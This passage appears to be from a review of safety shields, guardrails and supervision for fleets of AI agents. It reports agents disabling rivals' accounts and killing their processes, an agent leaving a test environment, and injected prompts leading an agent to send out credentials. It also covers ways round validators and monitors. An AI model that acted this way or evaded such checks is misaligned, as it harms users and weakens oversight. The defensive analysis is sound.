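Spera speeds up the check at joining by preparing a list of minimal unsafe sets, which are combinations of capabilities that lead to something forbidden but become safe if any one member is removed. A group is unsafe if and only if its pooled capabilities include one of these sets. In the telecoms example, a payment agent tries to join a session that can already read billing history. The gate finds the pair "billing history and payment records" on its list, so it admits the agent only without access to payment records.

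New rules can make the list out of date. Suppose an operator adds a tool that needs capabilities a and b and produces something forbidden. A group with only a can't use the tool, but it could if an agent with b joined, so the pair has to go on the list as soon as the tool is added. Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, identifies keeping this list current as an open problem.

The list can also become long. If a forbidden outcome needs ten inputs and the group can get each one in either of two ways, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, minimal unsafe sets. Running the full check whenever an agent joins avoids the need for a list.

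The same paper translates the framework into Datalog, a database language made of if-then rules, so existing methods for updating databases apply. These methods can speed up a larger audit, which also lists what the group could safely gain next. In the system with 1,000 capabilities, repeating that audit from scratch would take about 16 million steps, but updating it after a change that affects only ten capabilities would take about 160,000.

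### Whether the list of capabilities can be complete

All these checks rely on accurate and complete lists of capabilities, rules and forbidden outcomes. If the model omits a rule, the check will approve a group that can reach a forbidden outcome that only that rule would have revealed.

The telecoms example contains a mistake that shows how easily people overlook a combination. Spera lists two minimal unsafe sets: the pair of billing history and payment records, and the forbidden ability to change payment details. But under the example's own rules, an agent that can classify a customer's request can also read billing history, and if it can look up the customer's record as well, it can read payment records. These two basic capabilities together therefore lead to the bulk export, but the list omits them.

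All three standard agents in the example have both capabilities, so by these rules each one is already unsafe alone, although Spera describes them as safe. The correct list has five entries, not two. The error doesn't affect the theorem, and checking every rule reveals it in a few steps. But it occurred even though the system had only 12 capabilities and its designer had written down every rule.

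For larger systems, Spera suggests learning the rules from records of past sessions. This works best for common combinations of capabilities, but Spera acknowledges that rare ones are the most likely to be dangerous and that finding them may take deliberate testing. Nobody could test every combination by hand, since 1,000 capabilities form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The model also leaves out the capabilities that people contribute when they take part in a session.

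A general-purpose agent is harder to check because it can write new programs. Franco and Gershenson point out that a list of approved tools does not limit what an agent can run if one of the tools is an interpreter, a program that executes other programs. The designer could enter "run code" as one capability, but would then need rules for everything that code might do. Without those rules, the check misses real dangers, but if the designer assumes that code can lead to anything, the check rejects every group that includes such an agent.

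A complete list is more realistic for a fixed set of narrow tools with enforced permissions, because the designer has to list only what the tools allow, rather than everything the agent might think of. The payment agent may think of many uses for customer data, but it cannot read a database that its permissions exclude. This works only if the no-bypass condition holds and none of the tools can run arbitrary programs with wider permissions.

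### Groups that become less safe without new capabilities

Even a complete list would miss some failures. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to single AI agents and to teams of nine agents running on the same model. Each team had a project manager and eight coders.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to favour one goal over the other.

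The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. In a second task, building a news recommender meant to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's result on one task was therefore a poor guide to its result on another.

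On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. The gap averaged 24 points across the models, and shrank to 4 when Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on the recommender task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

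A single agent had access to everything it needed to build a safer program, so pooling capabilities does not explain these results. The agents kept to their own parts, and none took responsibility for the whole. "Safe" also has a looser meaning here, because the agents were choosing a trade-off and had no strictly forbidden outcome to avoid. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that group failures were also frequent when agents competed for resources, passed work along a chain or made decisions together.

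Srinivasan and colleagues reduced the gap most reliably by having the project manager write a safety document for the whole system and giving one coder responsibility for the system's safety, with the authority to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back into the range of the single agents. On the recommender task, it brought the teams within a few points of the single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, which still had a gap of 8 points. Neither telling every coder to take responsibility for safety nor having the coders review one another's work reliably closed the gap on the sepsis task.

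## What this means for supervising fleets of AI agents

Srinivasan and colleagues made one agent responsible for a program's safety, but this still leaves safety to that agent's judgement. A safety shield would block harmful actions whatever the agents decided. Each agent here is a large language model, a system that produces text, running in a loop. The model receives a record of what has happened so far and outputs a request for a tool call, such as editing a file, querying a database or messaging another agent. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result, so a shield, which developers usually call a guardrail, can sit between the request and its execution. The guarantee of such a shield depends on the same five conditions as the robot's.

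### State, model and specification

The robot's shield needed a distance and a speed, but a software agent's surroundings include files, permissions, account balances, running jobs and unread messages. Many agents keep no record of these apart from the text of the session so far. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, trace two kinds of failure to the lack of a separate record. In one test, an agent calculated an average profit correctly, then repeated the same calculation until it ran out of turns. In another, an agent refused to delete a patient's record, then read the database and tried to delete the record anyway. The study used only four tasks, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results are weak evidence of how common these failures are today.

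*MENTOR* (2026) supplies the missing state by treating a task as a game, much as a synthesised shield does. A second language model, the labeller, turns text into structured events, and fixed rules then decide which tool calls are unsafe. The shield can block a call and explain why, or change the probabilities of the agent's next words while the agent writes the call. The rules are exact, but they depend on the labeller, so if it records a pending refund as complete, the shield checks the wrong state.

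Some of the information a shield needs never appears in the agent's command. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a user who told an agent, "cancel my job". The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The delete command would look the same whether the job belonged to that user or to a colleague. By Wan and colleagues' result on identical readings, a shield that checks only the command cannot reliably allow the deletion in one case and block it in the other, so it also needs the ownership records.

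Engineers already have good models of some systems that agents operate. *SiLR* (2026), a shield for agents that control a power grid, runs each proposed call in a simulation first. Software can be easier to test than robots, because an operator can often copy a database and try a change on the copy. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists such dry runs among the usual safeguards. But a copy covers only the operator's own system, and nobody can test in advance how a customer or another company's agent will respond to a message. For an outside tool, the shield may have only the tool's description to rely on. *Agentao* (2026), which presents software for running agents under set policies, warns that such descriptions may be incomplete, outdated or deliberately misleading.

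Specifying what counts as harm is often harder than predicting what an action will do. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free disk space. It finds a backup folder named "active", misreads the name and deletes the contents, which are the database's only current restore points. The command is well formed, and the agent has permission to run it. A rule against deleting any backup would prevent this, but it would also block the routine clean-up the agent is there to do.

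Some harms fit an exact rule, such as "never spend more than $50" or "never open the database to the public internet". Whether other actions are harmful depends on what people would want. In another of Anthropic's cases, an agent tried to share a script through an outside service to get help with debugging. The safety check blocked it because the user might have considered the script confidential.

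### Stopping an agent and closing the gaps

Most guardrails respond to danger by refusing the action. Refusing is usually safe if the agent hasn't changed anything yet, but refusing halfway through a database move may leave two incomplete copies. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that had to bring a shopping cart under budget before a fixed checkout time, so the user would overspend if the agent stopped acting.

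A refusal can also block repairs. If a power grid is already in violation, a shield that accepts only completely safe results will reject every step of a multi-step repair. SiLR instead compares the violations on each branch of the grid before and after a step, and counts the step as an improvement only if no branch gets worse. This is stricter than Ohnemus and colleagues' rule for platoons, which only requires the group's total violation to fall.

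For many software agents, the recoverable states are those from which someone can still undo the damage. A payment or an email may be impossible to undo, so the last safe moment to intervene is just before it is sent. The survey therefore recommends human approval for irreversible actions in high-stakes settings, although approval costs money and slows the agent down.

In practice, there are many routes around a shield in software, even though designers' control over every connection seems to make the no-bypass condition easier to meet. Agentao's designers acknowledge that outside extensions may have effects that Agentao does not control. An agent without a permission may ask another agent that has it. People can also let harmful actions through. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved about 93% of permission requests. In one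 incident, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt, and the agent read cloud credentials and sent them out. AI companies also disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had left test environments.

### A guardrail that learns to recover

Pandya and colleagues carry the idea of a recoverable set over to agents that read and write text. The designer defines a failure margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the budget minus the cart total. A state's safety value is then

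V = max over policies (min over time of the margin)

The guardrail ReGuard is a small language model that learns to estimate a safety value for each action an agent proposes. This value is the closest the agent will come to failure if it does its best to stay safe from then on. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. If the estimate is too low, ReGuard substitutes the action it estimates to be safest.

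In the main test, the agent steered a simulated car past obstacles using only written descriptions of the scene. The researchers first let each recovery policy drive the whole way:

| Recovery policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the car's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

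ReGuard came fairly close to the policy that had the car's exact position, but it detected only 56% of the actions that led to failure because it overestimated its ability to recover afterwards.

Pandya and colleagues also paired a strong recovery policy with a monitor that checked only whether the next action would cause a crash. Success hardly improved, because the monitor raised the alarm when it was too late to recover, as it is for the robot 1.5 m from the wall at 2 m/s.

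In the shopping test, the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o, a larger model with no special training, each stayed within the $50 budget from seven of eight starting carts. In a third test, ReGuard could only give written advice to a simulated driver. It cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4%, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% when the driver ignored advice that did not sound urgent.

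These are measured success rates, not proofs. The method also needs a fixed specification and a simulator that reliably reports safety outcomes. The tests involved one shielded agent at a time, so they do not cover problems that arise when several agents recover at once.

### Contracts between reasoning agents

*VACS* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) applies assume-guarantee contracts to panels of agents that answer questions together. An action here is a single step of reasoning. Each agent's shield checks the step against formal rules, such as not contradicting an established fact. If the step fails, the shield generates alternatives, discards those that fail the check and picks the best of the rest. If none passes, the agent abstains.

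The VACS proof requires that each agent keep its guarantee if its assumptions hold, that all the guarantees together imply all the assumptions, and that they also imply the group stays consistent. The guarantees are therefore circular, like those of two cars that each keep to the speed limit if the other does. VACS breaks the circle by induction over rounds, which requires all agents to act in lockstep. Most working agents act whenever they are ready, so the proof does not cover them.

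The panels were 85.4% accurate on medical questions, 95.0% on mathematics and 90.0% on cybersecurity incidents, with almost no logical inconsistencies. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad describe these tests as a proof of concept. The guarantee covers only the rules the checker can apply, and an answer can follow all of them and still be wrong.

VACS also makes an agent's safety specification depend on the agent's own objective. The system infers what each agent values from its past behaviour, then leaves out rules for values to which the agent gives negligible weight. "Safety" is one of the values it considers, so under the paper's formula, an agent that had shown almost no concern for safety would get a shield without the safety rule, although it probably needs that rule most.

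### Voting on risky changes

Semantic Quorum Assurance covers changes to cloud infrastructure, such as opening a firewall. An agent cannot make these changes directly. It submits a proposal that lists the operations and the conditions that must hold afterwards, along with a signed record of what it observed. A control program then picks a panel of other AI agents, called validators, with different model families and roles, such as security auditor or database administrator.

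Each validator works in isolation with a read-only copy of the relevant data, then votes. The control program gives more weight to validators with a good record and requires stronger agreement for riskier changes. Some roles also have a veto. A separate gate makes the change only after checking the votes and their signatures.

He and Yu tested the system on 500 scenarios based on typical infrastructure work. A single validator approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, and the panel approved 0.3%. These rates exclude ambiguous scenarios, where a panel would probably do worst. The median delay was between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk.

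The gate guarantees that no change goes through without the required votes, as long as its computer and keys are secure. The votes themselves can be wrong with some probability, and He and Yu do not aim to prove that approved changes are safe. An agent that rewords a rejected proposal also gets another chance to have it wrongly approved.

The gate can also miss conflicts between changes that are pending at the same time. Each vote applies to one numbered version of the system's state, so the gate can reject an out-of-date approval. But large systems number versions separately for different resources to avoid a bottleneck. Two changes to different resources could then each pass while the other was still waiting, even if they were unsafe together, like the two robots that both decide to go through the doorway.

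### Simplex across a hierarchy

Agents that operate machines can often rely on physics for a final check. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) applies the simplex architecture across three layers of agents, which plan, choose actions and carry them out. Learned models replace the advanced controller. A rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits, and a validated method, such as a physics simulation or a collision-avoidance algorithm, makes the final decision. Language models translate people's instructions and help them review evidence, but make no decisions that affect safety.

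GURU raised the share of usable airflow simulations for unfamiliar aircraft shapes from under 1% to 74% in 100 cases, and it coordinated simulated teams of 200 aircraft. The first result measures performance, not accidents prevented. Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for the company that built GURU, say that several of the mechanisms for controlling a nuclear reactor, its most demanding use, are still research targets.

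Du and Chan's *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) reports a similar division of labour across the control systems it surveys. The language model adjusts targets every few seconds or minutes, and a fast, certified controller keeps the machine stable in between. If the model fails to answer, the controller keeps using the last target. Control theorists can treat a wrong answer as a disturbance and show that the machine tolerates it, but only if they can bound how wrong the answer is likely to be. Du and Chan call this argument a design template rather than a theorem, and consider the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

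Both designs need something trustworthy underneath the language model, such as the power grid equations that engineers have tested for decades. An agent that negotiates with customers or reorganises a company's files usually has no equivalent.

### When many agents share one fault

Putting more agents or checkers in charge helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several parts at once. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, experience in nuclear plants suggests that the main common-cause concern is a software fault repeated in every copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

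Suppose two checkers each approve a share p of unsafe actions, and both must approve before an action can run. If ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that gets past both is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 18.5%, the rate for a single validator in He and Yu's test, this gives:

| Correlation between mistakes | Unsafe actions that both approve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 11.0% |
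| 1 | 18.5% |

In the last row, the second checker adds nothing. He and Yu therefore assume a high correlation, up to 1, between validators from the same model family unless they have better evidence. Using different models reduces the correlation but may not remove it, because the models may have learned from similar data. An attacker could also hide instructions in a proposal that every validator has to read.

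Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) documents how similarly copies of one model can behave. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

The effect was more serious when agents had to share a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 per second, to get their own jobs accepted. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. A single agent behaving this way might have been harmless. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and may run on different models.

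Identical agents have the advantage of taking less work to verify, because one computed shield can serve them all, as in the ten-car platoon. But any error in that shield is then repeated in every car.

### How companies supervise large teams now

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest documented teams of AI agents. The team's 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One lead agent divided the work among the other 999, and no researcher directed them.

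Each agent ran on its own virtual machine without internet access. It could connect only to a gateway, which passed requests to the language model, a shared code repository and a shared database. A classifier judged whether each command and file edit was acceptable before it ran. A separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline.

The gateway enforces the no-bypass condition, and the classifier does a shield's job without a formal specification. The offline monitor can look for patterns across the whole team, but it is not a shield because it cannot block an action before it happens. The task suited this arrangement unusually well because the agents needed nothing from the internet and a proof checker tested every step of the result. Agents that deal with customers or update live software need a gateway that lets much more through.

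In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier replaces most human approvals. According to Forkast, it blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands and let through about 17% of "overeager" actions. With the same rate of wrongful blocks, if 1,000 agents each ran 200 harmless commands, the classifier would block about 800 of them. Ordinary permission rules reduce the classifier's load by approving most of Claude Code's actions before they reach it.

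Smaller teams often run with looser supervision. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler in a shared codebase without active human intervention. *Fences, not Sandboxes* (Yegge, 2026) describes a team of 50 to 60 agents that develop a video game. Eighteen long-lived copies of Claude Fable 5 head the team's departments, and only agents running on that model may talk to people.

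Yegge expects laws, rather than containment programs, to govern AI systems, and thinks the current focus on control suits weaker models. More capable models may infer what a user wants better than any fixed rule can specify it. But Yegge's evidence is ten weeks of one developer's work, and all eighteen AI department heads share any blind spots their model has.

Better judgement also does not make the worst case less severe. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

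### Whether anyone can write the model and the specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the most ambitious use of these ideas, which is to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. These guarantees are built from three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that people can check.

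One reason for this approach is that tests cover only the situations testers thought of, and a capable system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Other safety-critical industries require more than a good test record. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one, so people could let an untrusted AI system find the proof and trust only a small program that checks it.

The verification part has become much more plausible since 2024. Anthropic reports that Claude agents completed the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before the 1,000-agent run, and that people wrote no mathematics for it beyond a one-line statement of the theorem. The agents produced 13 million lines of code, and a computer checked every step.

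Fermat's Last Theorem has an exact one-line statement and needs no model of the physical world, so that success is hard to repeat for a goal like "run this company's servers without harming its customers", which has neither advantage. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof covers only symbols, so a guarantee about the world is only as good as the model behind it. The harms that people fear most, such as a new pathogen, involve biology and human behaviour too complex to model in the detail a proof would need. Even with a good model, somebody would have to measure the starting conditions accurately.

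Supporters can answer that this guarantee, like every shield's, always depended on the world model, and that a stated assumption is easier to examine than a developer's confidence. A wide model with margins for error may also be enough where a precise one is impossible. But wide margins can keep agents from reaching their goals, as happened with the robots that froze on the way.

Zheng and colleagues propose a narrower programme that would verify only the components and interfaces engineers can describe exactly, rather than the large model itself, and use a simplex architecture to catch failures at run time. Language models could draft the specifications, and independent tools would check the drafts for consistency and compare them with the system's actual behaviour. In effect, the researchers concede much of the critics' point about open-ended harms but keep using proofs where proofs work.

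So far, the strongest guarantees cover things that software can define exactly, such as whether a change has the required signatures. Where the harm depends on meaning or intention, researchers report error rates instead of guarantees. Nobody has yet produced a proof that covers everything a general-purpose agent might do.

### Implications for designing a fleet

None of these studies tested a complete design for a large fleet. The four recommendations below are inferences from their results and from the earlier work on robots.

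Operators can reduce coupling between agents by giving them separate permissions and resources. Air-traffic planners similarly keep aircraft far apart so that onboard systems rarely have to resolve a conflict. Zhang, Peng and colleagues found that a single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the runs at that size had to stop or restart. Separate virtual machines removed that problem.

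Agents that share control of a system can also come into conflict. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling them about one another. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing the others' processes. In 98% of runs with Mythos 5, a recent model, they eventually agreed on a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Operators can prevent agents from disabling one another's accounts, however the conflict develops, by not giving them permission to do so.

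Keeping agents separate also stops them from improving each other's work, and some resources have to be shared. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) describes four simulated settings in which several users' agents drew on a common resource, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone.

When agents share a limited resource, a single gate should enforce the hard limit. Suppose 100 agents share a daily budget of $10,000. Because the limit depends only on the total spent, the gate has to store just that one number, however many agents there are. A joint shield that tracked everything the agents were doing would be too large to build.

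The gate has to check the total and deduct the payment in one step. Otherwise, two agents could each see $100 left and each spend $80. Database transactions can prevent this, and the 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem relied on them for simultaneous updates to their shared records. Without a gate, the operator could give each agent its own $100 budget. The agents then don't need to communicate, because any combination of permitted spending is safe, but an agent that needs $150 cannot use what the others leave. Operators have the same choice between a gate and separate limits for computing time, messages and requests to a shared queue.

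Where agents exchange work or information, designers should define a contract at the interface. A contract for a message could specify what the data means, where it came from and how long it stays valid. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a component report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that the next one doesn't treat a guess as a fact. They also advise versioning each contract, because the models behind it will change.

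Software has to enforce at least part of the contract, because agents can ignore instructions in a prompt. Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from placing a group order until they had read their messages, which rescued more failed orders than rerunning the task. The rule guaranteed that agents opened their messages before ordering, but it could not make them understand what they read.

Finally, operators should repeat the safety checks when the fleet changes. Before a new agent or tool joins, they should check the combined permissions of the whole group, as Spera's method does. When an agent is retrained for a new goal, exact rules about which actions are allowed still hold, but a classifier's measured error rate may not. The agent may propose actions that the classifier has rarely seen, so the operator has to measure the rate again.

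Updating the model behind the whole fleet combines several of these changes, because it alters every agent at once and perhaps the checkers too. Updating a few agents first would limit the damage from a shared fault, but the old and new versions would then be working together, so the operator would also have to test the mixture.
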